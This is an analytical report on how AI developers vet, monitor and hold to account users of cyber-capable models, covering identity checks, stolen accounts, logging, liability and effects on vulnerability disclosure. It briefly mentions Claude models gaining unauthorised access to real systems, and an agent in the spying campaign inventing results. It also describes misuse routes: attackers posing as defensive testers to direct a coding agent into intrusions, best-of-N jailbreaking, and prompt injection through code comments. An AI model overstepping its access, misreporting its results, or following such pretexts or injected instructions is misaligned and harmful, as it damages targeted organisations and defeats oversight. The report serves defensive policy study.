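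The evidence of permission is weaker. In-house and government teams confirm that they get approval for every test, but the list does not require them to submit the approvals. One practical reason is that a team applying in October can't produce permission for a test that a colleague will request in March. A smaller firm's client reference shows that one client hired it in the past year, but doesn't show whether the firm has permission to test its next target.

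Anthropic tries to make the evidence hard to fake. It prefers links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Organisations seeking Red Team Access must also attest that they carry out background checks on staff. Of the listed requirements, this comes closest to testing intent, but a background check can only find past misconduct that somebody recorded. It can't predict whether a tester with a clean record will later fall into debt and become open to a bribe.

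### A stated purpose and a verified one

The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 depended on the attackers' false claim that they were doing defensive testing. The targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The attackers had built a program that handed tasks to Anthropic's coding agent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent looked for weaknesses, collected login details, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data. People made a few of the decisions and had to check the agent's work, because it sometimes invented results.

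A check on names might not have stopped a state-sponsored group, because a state can issue genuine passports and register genuine companies. Verifying the group's purpose would have been a much bigger obstacle, because the operators would have needed permission from some thirty organisations in unrelated industries, and a phone call to any of them could have revealed that they didn't have it.

Phone calls are too slow for routine testing, but software can do some of the checking. Anthropic already makes applicants who use Claude through a cloud provider run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it. A developer could ask for similar proof about a target. For example, a bank would place a code on its test server, and the model would check for the code before attacking. An intruder who already controlled the server could also place the code, so the check would prove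 control of the server, not ownership. It also wouldn't stop a user from copying an exploit and running it elsewhere. It would still have seriously hindered a group trying to break into thirty networks for the first time.

### What happened when researchers posed as risky customers

Only organisations can apply for the levels meant for exploit-writing, so the reliability of company checks matters a great deal. Financial firms have run such checks for decades. Criminals use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide who owns money. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) cites a review of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

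International rules require that authorities be able to trace a company to the people who control it. In practice this depends on the agents who set up companies and are supposed to check their clients' identities. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do this. Around 2011, posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent required.

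The researchers assigned versions of the email at random. The control version came from a low-risk country such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the customer worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption. In the terrorism version, he came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned legal penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. An agent fully complied with the rules only if it required a certified copy of a government photo ID.

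| Version of the email | No reply | Refused | Required certified ID | Required weaker ID | Required no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Legal penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

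These figures come from the international sample, which included only a few American agents. The customer who looked corrupt got fewer replies, but was offered an untraceable company about as often as the customer from Denmark. Agents were more careful about terrorism. Mentioning penalties did not make them more likely to require certified ID, and offering extra money made them less likely to.

In 48% of all the replies in the study, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identification at all. A customer would have had to approach about 12 agents on average to get a company without showing any ID. Checks on AI users can be judged the same way, because an attacker who can apply to several developers needs only one of them to make a mistake.

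Agents in tax havens did better at checking identity than those in rich countries. Of the American agents who replied, 41.5% required no ID, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Findley and colleagues also found near-perfect records in several countries that regulate these agents. The results suggest that identity checks work better when somebody supervises the people who carry them out.

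Written rules are a poor substitute for supervision. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the agents' behaviour with official grades for each country's laws. The grades for the rule on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation, and the grades for two related rules explained almost none.

Stricter rules did not seem to help over time either. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report a second round of emails in 2020 and 2021. This time 10% of emails brought an offer with no ID required, up from 8.7%, and 5.6% brought a demand for certified ID, down from 9.7%. The researchers contacted a different set of agents, so compliance may not have worsened, but there was no sign that it had improved. Many countries had meanwhile opened public registers of company owners without checking the entries,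 and Britain's included a Mr Jesus Christ with "Heaven" as his place of residence.

Banks were no better at telling customers apart. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent banks thousands of requests to open company accounts and found that the banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. One explanation they consider is that banks follow a set routine.

Unlike these agents, an AI company would suffer badly if an approved customer carried out a famous attack, and it has few enough applicants for the top level of access to study each one. It is more like them at the lower levels, where staff process many applications quickly and could easily start checking only that the forms are complete. Researchers could test this in the same way, by sending applications from invented security firms and counting how many OpenAI and Anthropic approve.

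KYC checks also have benefits that this kind of experiment doesn't measure. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards, says they help keep criminals out of the financial system and help the police investigate. An attacker who has given a real name also has more to lose. But FATF warned in its 2025 guidance that checks can exclude people. Its president said most of those excluded are not higher risk, and that banks turn them away because of cost or missing papers.

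The guidance describes some remedies. Sweden's migration agency confirms asylum seekers' identities online so that they can open bank accounts. Singapore has limited, more closely monitored accounts for people who pose a higher risk, including some former offenders. An AI company could similarly let a colleague or a software foundation vouch for a researcher who lacks the usual documents, and give that researcher narrower access at first.

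### How many attackers get through

A developer can't work out how many malicious applicants it has accepted from a low error rate alone, because the number also depends on how many apply. If 1,000 apply and the developer wrongly accepts 5% of them, 50 gain access. Halving the error rate would reduce that to 25, but the number would return to 50 if a more powerful model attracted twice as many malicious applicants.

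Repeated attempts let more attackers through. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, which is fair to honest people who forgot a document. If 1,000 attackers each tried ten times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, about 400 would get in. The real number should be much lower if the developer keeps records and compares them, because reviewers can then recognise returning applicants.

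A technical error in the check can also affect several users at once. OpenAI had to remove some individual members of Daybreak Blue after such an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again.

### When an approved account serves the wrong person

Attackers who can't pass a check can use the account of someone who has. If a programme had 10,000 honest members and thieves took over 0.5% of their accounts in a year, another 50 attackers would have access, as many as in the first example.

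There is already a market for such accounts. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and resell access at a profit. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that developers in China, where American companies don't officially offer their models, can buy use of Claude for as little as a tenth of the normal price. The sellers include "account farms", and some parts of the trade exploit people who supply their biometric data. Someone paid to pass a check has a genuine document and a matching face, so a better test for forgeries won't catch them. Banks face the same problem. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) covers an investigation into the sale of bank accounts that have already passed KYC checks.

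According to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web, a small group got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, apparently by guessing its web address from the company's usual naming pattern. One member worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, as Fortune (2026) reports. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

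Stricter checks on the companies in Project Glasswing would not have kept this group out, because it reportedly got in with the help of someone who already had a legitimate role. Similarly, a penetration tester at an approved customer might use the model on behalf of a criminal. Anthropic limits this risk by restricting Red Team Access to members of the team named in the application, but it has to trust the employer to choose them well.

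A front company is harder to detect because all its documents may be genuine. Anthropic's requirement that a smaller testing firm has existed for at least a year will stop criminals who won't wait that long. But a well-funded intelligence service could register a company, hire two certified testers and do honest work for a client while it waited. Checking the company's evidence more carefully would not help, because the evidence would be true.

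### Why OpenAI requires a physical key

OpenAI gave existing individual members of Daybreak until 1 October 2026 to meet its requirement for a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the key from the identity check, which connects a person to an account once. The key helps show that the same person is logging in later.

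A password is easy to steal because the user has to type it, and may type it into a fake website. A passkey replaces the password with two linked cryptographic keys, a public one held by the website and a private one held by the user's device. At each login, the website sends a new random number and the device signs it with the private key. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one.

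Many passkeys are stored on a phone or in a password manager, which may copy them to the owner's other devices. OpenAI doesn't accept these passkeys for Daybreak. It requires the private key to stay on a physical device that cannot export it, so a thief has to steal the device.

Attackers can also get in through account recovery. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls somebody's email or phone number can often request a password reset. OpenAI therefore turns off recovery by email and text message for these accounts, but a member who loses every key and recovery code may then lose the account for good.

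Even a physical key protects only the login. Afterwards, the service gives the user's device a session token, a piece of data that stands in for the login until it expires. Anyone who copies the token can act as the user without the password or the key, as Gizmodo explains in an article on the trade in stolen AI logins. OpenAI shortens sessions so that a stolen token works for less time. Anthropic's Defense Access similarly limits API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. It allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow no API keys. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to register the network addresses they connect from, so a stolen API key should not work on a thief's own network.

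These measures work against thieves. They do nothing about a member who sells access and hands over the key.

### The privacy cost

To confirm a name, the companies have to collect data that criminals want. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic's policy covers an image of the identity document, the ID number, the date of birth and an image of the user. The data can also include measurements of the face, which a user can't change after a theft the way they could change a password.

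The verification company Persona holds the images. Anthropic keeps none on its own systems but can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. It says it doesn't train models on this data. Using a specialist means fewer copies, but OpenAI uses Persona too, so a single breach could expose the data of both companies' applicants. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that about 2,500 files linked to Persona were accessible on a US government-authorised system, although it is unclear how sensitive they were.

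Security researchers have a particular reason to worry, because a list of people permitted to write exploits, including their home addresses and employers, would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe or hack.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

Cryptographic credentials could reduce this drawback. Suppose a professional body has examined Maria, a penetration tester, and wants to let her prove privately that she was examined.

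1. The body makes a digital certificate with her name, date of birth and qualification, signs it and sends it to her phone. Anyone can check the signature, but only the body can produce it.
2. When Maria applies to an AI company, her phone calculates a proof that she holds a certificate with a valid signature and that it includes the qualification. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, because it shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
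3. The company checks the proof with the body's public key. It never learns Maria's name, and it doesn't have to contact the body, which therefore doesn't learn which AI company she uses.

A simpler design has the body sign a scrambled version of each fact, so that Maria can choose to unscramble only her qualification. But the same signature would appear each time she used the certificate, so two companies could compare records and learn that they had the same customer. A zero-knowledge proof prevents companies from matching her records this way.

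Anonymity would also let Maria open a hundred accounts with one certificate. The usual solution is for her phone to calculate a pseudonym from the company's name and a secret in the certificate. She would always have the same pseudonym at OpenAI and a different one at Anthropic. OpenAI could then limit her to one account or ban her, and the two companies still couldn't link their records.

The same method could help show that a tester has permission. A bank could sign a credential stating that its holder may attack three named servers until Friday, which would be better evidence than the tester's word. The AI company would know the targets and the time limit without learning who the tester is.

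But a credential is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. If a professional body certifies people without checking who they are, as many company agents did in the shell-company experiment, the proof will be worthless in practice even though it is mathematically valid. Maria could also lend her phone to somebody else. And no organisation can certify what she intends to do with an exploit.

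Privacy also conflicts with investigation. If Maria attacked a hospital, the AI company could give the police only a pseudonym. The professional body could keep the power to reveal her name, but then Maria would have to trust it to do so only when it should.

Neither company's current process works this way for individuals. Anthropic rejects all digital and mobile IDs, including mobile driving licences, although some of these can already prove a single fact, such as the holder's age, without revealing the holder's other details. Maria would have to present her passport or another physical government ID.

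## How are approved users held to account?

An approved user could pass every check and start working for a criminal a month later. An identity check can't prevent that, but it lets the developer know whose account the requests come from. This helps only if somebody keeps a record of the requests, notices the change and acts on it. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for a less restricted model.

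### Why one request is not enough

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, under a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. By default, OpenAI also keeps its misuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule with an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that judges each request separately and keeps no record of it will miss the pattern, which is obvious to anyone who looks at all 300 together. Spying campaigns can be missed in a similar way, because their separate steps may look like ordinary security work.

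Automated systems search the stored data first. Anthropic's staff can't normally read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems flag. Human review is particularly useful because approved testers routinely write exploits, and a reviewer could notice that a bank's tester has started attacking a shop.

Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If a hospital discovers a break-in six weeks after it happens, the attacker's prompts may be gone.

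### Connecting a request to a person

A record showing only that somebody at a large bank asked for an exploit does little to hold anyone to account. Anthropic therefore requires customers of its programming service to assign the looser safeguards to a separate workspace, not the default one. A workspace is a section of the customer's account with its own members. Anthropic also advises customers to use a different workspace for each level of access. OpenAI has a similar rule for projects in its API.

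API keys make it harder to identify a person, because several people and programs can share one. Anthropic requires customers to turn off API keys in workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a customer's own computer system confirms the identity of a particular program and the program receives a temporary credential. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI requires single sign-on, so employees log in through their employer's system. The employer can then remove access for anyone who leaves.

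The companies also ask customers to name specific people. OpenAI tells a new Daybreak customer to name the person who will run its first task and the person who will review it. A firm that wants to use Anthropic's programme to serve clients must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service. If the service causes harm, the firm's managers will find it harder to claim that they didn't know.

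An employee's name is less informative when an AI agent does the work, because the employee may have started the agent and left it unattended. In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged, but did not require, Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block destructive ones.

Both companies can remove customers who break the rules. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to suspend a customer's access with whatever notice the programme's own terms provide, which may be none. Suspension is a serious threat to a testing firm that depends on the model, but much less of one to a criminal who has already copied an exploit. The criminal has more to fear from the police, who could use the stored prompts as evidence.

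### Why a security firm can't share its access

Suppose a testing firm with Red Team Access built a website where its clients could type requests straight into Claude Mythos. Anthropic has checked the firm but knows nothing about the clients, and every request would appear in Anthropic's records under the firm's name. A criminal could skip the identity check by becoming a client.

That is why both companies require separate approval for client work. Anthropic calls the work a managed service when the firm's own staff use the model, and a constrained product when clients use software that doesn't give them direct access to the model. A firm that offers a constrained product must allow data retention.

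For example, a program that scans a client's code every night and returns a list of repairs could qualify as a constrained product. It would no longer qualify if the firm added a chat box, because the client could then ask for an exploit. Anthropic treats serving clients without approval as grounds for removal.

OpenAI runs a partner programme whose members include Accenture, NCC Group and CrowdStrike. Partners can build the model into a product with "curated outputs", or their trained staff can operate it for a client. In either case, the partner can't transfer its access to the client, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The safeguards vary with the work and can include monitoring, human oversight and agreed limits on what the partner may test.

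These rules still leave a lot to the security firm, which has to make sure that the client owns the system being attacked, because a penetration tester's finished report may contain a working exploit. Constrained products are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A model that scans a client's code reads everything in it, including any instructions the client has written in the comments. Those instructions could let the client direct a model that the product is supposed to keep out of reach.

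### Who may read a defender's prompts?

A browser maker that searches its own code for flaws may send the model secret source code and details of unrepaired flaws. A month of those prompts would be very valuable to an attacker. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have legal duties that restrict who may see their data. Many such customers had arranged zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer processes a prompt and then discards it.

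Anthropic's June rule overrode those arrangements for its strongest models. After customers objected, the company announced a compromise in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches recent activity for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers can choose the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers also have to find people to deal with the alerts.

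OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. It also searches stored requests for patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read them. But according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer.

| Arrangement | Where prompts are stored | Who receives an alert | Who can read flagged prompts |
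|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer, with a short signal to OpenAI | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares them |

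Sending alerts to the customer works well when the problem is a stolen login or a dishonest employee, because the employer wants to know. It fails if the customer is a front company, because the alert goes to the attackers. Anthropic's announcement does not mention Anthropic receiving a signal like the one OpenAI gets. OpenAI's signal gives it a chance to stop a front company, but its staff would have to decide without seeing the prompts. An alert about exploit-writing at a penetration-testing firm, for example, might mean only that the firm was doing its job.

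Some approved users currently leave no stored prompts. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. Its October rules let organisations with such an exemption use every model in the Cyber Verification Program without retention, as long as the work is internal. These customers are probably established companies, so few are likely to be fronts. But an established company's login details can still be stolen, and Anthropic gives such theft from business customers as one reason for monitoring across requests.

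Anthropic's programme normally requires human review of automated alerts, but in October Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, through which some customers use Claude, did not support that review. Anthropic therefore temporarily admitted only Bedrock customers exempt from data retention. Oddly, this meant that Bedrock customers willing to let Anthropic keep their prompts had to wait or use another route. Google's cloud service does support the review, but customers there must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model.

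OpenAI approves customers for zero data retention (ZDR) and Daybreak separately. API customers who want GPT-6 Cyber with ZDR generally have to set up Private Safety Processing too. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, and its staff may then read flagged prompts. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to honest companies, but it also gives a company that is misusing the model a chance to stop before staff can read its prompts.

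People who work alone have the least privacy. Anthropic's June rule still applies to subscribers outside its business plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's new system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention. An independent researcher who finds a serious flaw in a browser may therefore have to leave the details on an AI company's servers for a month, while the browser's maker can keep them in its own storage.

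### Who checks the developer?

Anthropic records every time a reviewer opens stored data, in a log that reviewers can't alter, and eligible organisations can get audit logs of access to their own data. Large banks also helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including the rules on when a person may look at their data. These measures protect customers from unnecessary access to their data, but they don't show the public whether Anthropic's monitoring catches attackers.

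To judge these programmes, outsiders need to know how many people apply at each level, how many the company accepts and later removes, and how often it wrongly blocks approved users. OpenAI's count of Daybreak users and Anthropic's selected cases of misuse don't include these figures. Neither do the companies' main help pages for the two programmes, which explain how to apply.

Neither company's published programme rules provide for an outside audit of admissions or removals. The US government helps review and decide applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access, so it is not an independent check on those decisions. Anthropic planned an independent review by the evaluator METR after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, but that review concerns the models' behaviour and would not show whether Anthropic had turned away the right applicants.

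Participants could tell the public more if the rules allowed it. Anthropic at first restricted what users of Mythos Preview could share, but in May it let them share information about threats with others who might have the same weaknesses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Such sharing helps other defenders protect themselves and gives outsiders some evidence of what the model finds.

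California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from a tester misusing an approved account to rob one company would normally fall well below that threshold. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to publish how many security professionals they admit, refuse or remove.

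### Who is liable for an approved customer's attack?

An approved tester who breaks into a hospital's computer systems without permission is responsible for the crime, and the hospital can sue the tester. It may also want to sue the developer, which has more money and had switched off safeguards for the tester.

The developers' contracts put much of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI makes Daybreak customers responsible for staying within the approved scope and the law. ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic* lists a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that requires customers to cover certain losses if a third party brings a claim against the company. For beta and preview services, Anthropic limits its own liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. But the hospital never signed these contracts, so they don't settle what the developer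 owes it. Neither Anthropic's Service Specific Terms nor OpenAI's Daybreak rules provide for compensating outsiders whom an approved user harms.

In the United States, the hospital would probably have to show that the developer was negligent. Courts are often reluctant to blame a company for somebody else's deliberate crime unless the company should have foreseen it. The developer could cite its identity checks and monitoring as evidence of reasonable care, while the hospital could quote OpenAI's statement that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks. A developer that ignored an alert about the tester would be in a much weaker position than one that had no warning.

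The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give some victims another way to seek compensation. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or the loss of private data. The hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its network, but a patient injured because the network failed might be able to claim. The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective, which could be difficult if it did what the developer had approved the tester to ask for.

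## Did restricted access help defenders, and whom did it leave out?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 so that the makers of widely used software could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. An international public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives some evidence of whether they did. A company that fixes a flaw usually publishes an entry there with the date, the affected product and often the finder's name. In November 2026, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used these entries to study the effects of Project Glasswing.

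### How much more did member firms find?

The study covers all 176,384 CVE entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. It follows 13 members of Glasswing: the 12 launch partners, one of which is Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May.

Mosk measured how much more disclosures grew at the member firms than at firms without the model. A simple count before and after April would mislead, because other AI tools were improving in the same months. The main comparison is with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, which could never join because Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia. Adding nine Russian firms made no difference, since they published only ten flaws in the period.

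This method works only if the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. Their trends did not differ significantly in the months before access. Mosk also ran the same test as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

Another comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. It stops in May because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, possibly including some of these firms.

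| Change at member firms after the launch | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | Up about 120% over six months | Up about 40% over two months |
| Share that attackers exploited within one month | Down about two thirds | No clear change |
| Share that attackers exploited within three months | No clear change | Down about two thirds |
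| Share that attackers were already exploiting at publication | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number that attackers exploited | Too few Chinese cases to estimate reliably | No clear change |

The average member firm published 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the 120% increase is about 36 more a month. The 40% figure is probably a better estimate of what early access added for a large Western company, which could already buy other American models. But it is imprecise, and one of Mosk's two statistical tests does not quite rule out a zero effect.

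Part of the gap between 120% and 40% comes from timing. The members' disclosures grew about 27% more than those of the Chinese firms in the first month of access and about 68% more in the second, and most of the difference appeared later. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations in April. If any of the 26 large firms were among them, the comparison understates the effect.

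The extra flaws included serious ones. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to Chinese firms, and flaws that an outsider can exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. The flaws also seem to be new discoveries rather than old reports the firms had held back, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32. Google and Microsoft had the biggest increases, but leaving out Google still gives a doubling overall.

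### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

After the launch, attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws that members published. But both before and after, members published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them. If its staff then find and publish another 100 that no attacker is using, the share falls from 2% to 1%, but customers suffer just as many attacks.

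This is still mildly good news. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, so the extra disclosures could have led to more attacks, but Mosk found no sign that they did. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall, and Mosk calls the drop in the share suggestive rather than established.

Supporters of early access mainly hope it will reduce the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. Members continued to have about four a month. Any fall would probably come later, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

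### What happened to outside researchers?

Large software companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. After April, these researchers were competing without Mythos Preview against company teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and they were no more likely to stop working.

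The 57% decline is small in absolute terms. Most researchers report few flaws, so for the 981 who had done most of their work on members' code, it means about one fewer report per person every two years. Some of the decline also seems to have started in 2025. While experienced researchers were moving to other companies' code, outsiders as a whole sent the member firms about three times as many reports as before, mostly from people who had no credits in 2024.

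The move probably helped other companies' customers, because skilled people were now searching code that Mythos Preview had not yet reached.

### What the comparison leaves open

Anthropic chose some of the best-equipped software companies in the world as members. The same model might do much less for a company with two security staff.

The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different rules. They must report flaws to a government ministry within two days and may not share the details with most foreign organisations. These rules date from 2021, and Mosk found no sign that China tightened them in 2026, so they should not distort a comparison of growth rates much. Limiting the comparison to 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name reduces the estimated increase from 120% to about 90%.

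The data also end when a company releases a repair. They don't show whether a hospital installed it the next day or never.

Most importantly, the study cannot show whether restricted release was better than open release, because it only compares members with non-members while the restriction was in force. A wider release would have let thousands more companies search their own code, but it would also have given attackers the same tool, and the data include neither effect. The June expansion comes closest to a test. From then on, disclosures at the 26 large firms grew by about a third more than at the Chinese and Russian firms, but this could easily be due to chance, and Anthropic has not said which of the 26 joined.

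### Why repair is now the bottleneck

Anthropic's own counts are much larger than the public ones. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to a Reuters report carried by KSEV Radio. More than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. By comparison, 176,384 CVE entries were published worldwide in almost three years. The two counts cover different things, because a flaw in a bank's private software would not normally get a public entry.

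A flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it, and repairs have fallen behind discoveries. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month.

Mosk found that members repaired flaws no more slowly than before the launch. The evidence comes from reports by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. But this measure leaves out flaws that have not yet been repaired and published. The earlier pace was also slow, with members repairing only 28% of the reported flaws within 90 days.

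Anthropic also has a backlog. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning important software projects produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to check only about 6,000. At that pace, checking the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the scans stopped.

Pesoli and colleagues explain the bottleneck by dividing the work of fixing a flaw into five stages: producing a report, checking that the flaw is real, showing how much damage it could do, preparing the repair, and reviewing and releasing the repair. With AI models, producing a report takes very little effort. The other stages still need people who know the program, although models can help.

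An invented example shows why cheaper scans don't solve this. A volunteer receives 100 reports, of which 60 describe real flaws. Checking each report takes an hour, and each repair takes four hours to prepare, review and release. That is 340 hours of work, or 68 weeks for someone with five free hours a week. Making the scan free wouldn't reduce those hours. But if every report came with a working demonstration and a good draft repair, checking might take 15 minutes and repairing two hours. The total would be 145 hours, or 29 weeks.

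A well-prepared organisation can find and repair bugs much faster. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of them rated high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla repaired 423 security bugs from all sources. Its engineers ran the model inside an existing testing system that removed duplicates, tracked each bug and checked the repairs, but few volunteer projects have a similar system.

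### Independent researchers and open-source maintainers

Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers may eventually need advanced cyber tools, according to SecurityBrief. Glasswing had about 200 members before the October merger, which is at most one for every thousand that may need the tools.

Independent researchers were the most surprising omission. Individuals found 53% of the flaws in Mosk's data, while companies' own teams were explicitly credited with only 4%. The company teams' real share is higher because many companies don't name a finder, but individuals clearly do much of the work. They were not eligible to use Mythos because Glasswing took organisations by invitation.

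The October changes removed part of that barrier. A researcher with a record of reported flaws can now apply for Defense Access, but it doesn't include exploit development, so bounty hunters still have a weaker tool than the company teams searching the same code. Beginners have no record to show, which is unfortunate because many of the recent outside reports came from newcomers.

Although the Linux Foundation was a launch partner, an unpaid maintainer of a small open-source project could not simply apply for access at first. Since October, maintainers too have been able to apply for Defense Access, and for most of them the main constraint is now time. Anthropic acknowledged in August that volunteers or nonprofit foundations often run these projects without enough people to defend them. Pesoli and colleagues warn that AI can increase the number of reports at machine speed while maintainers'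 capacity stays the same.

The Linux Foundation's record is a small hint that access may not be enough. Its disclosures rose from about 9 a month to 13 in April and May, then fell to fewer than 10, while Google's rose from 70 to 671. These figures leave out the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and one member's record is weak evidence. But the pattern is what one would expect if the model helped most where many people were ready to deal with its findings.

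### Small firms, hospitals and local governments

Since October, a small company with a security team has been able to apply for Mythos without an invitation, but it still has to pay for it, and many small companies have no security team. Customers can use Anthropic's scanning product without direct access to the model, but it is available only on the company's Enterprise plan, usage is charged, and a person must approve each repair. Small testing firms also have to complete the paperwork for Red Team Access.

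Many small companies also don't write their own software. A dentist's office would gain more from promptly installing security updates from its software vendors than from access to a frontier model.

Hospitals and local governments are mainly short of staff, but eligibility also mattered while Glasswing was separate. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that organisations had to meet security requirements before they could use the model. This made entry hardest for those with the weakest security.

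Funding is becoming easier to find. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) describes a programme in which Anthropic gives state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for its Claude models and weekly technical training. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. Awards of that size would cover 150 of the tens of thousands of governments in the United States. The training is useful, but a town's only computer technician may be too busy to attend every week.

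OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised access is much larger. OpenAI gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with few security resources. Hospitals aren't named, though a nonprofit hospital would seem to fit.

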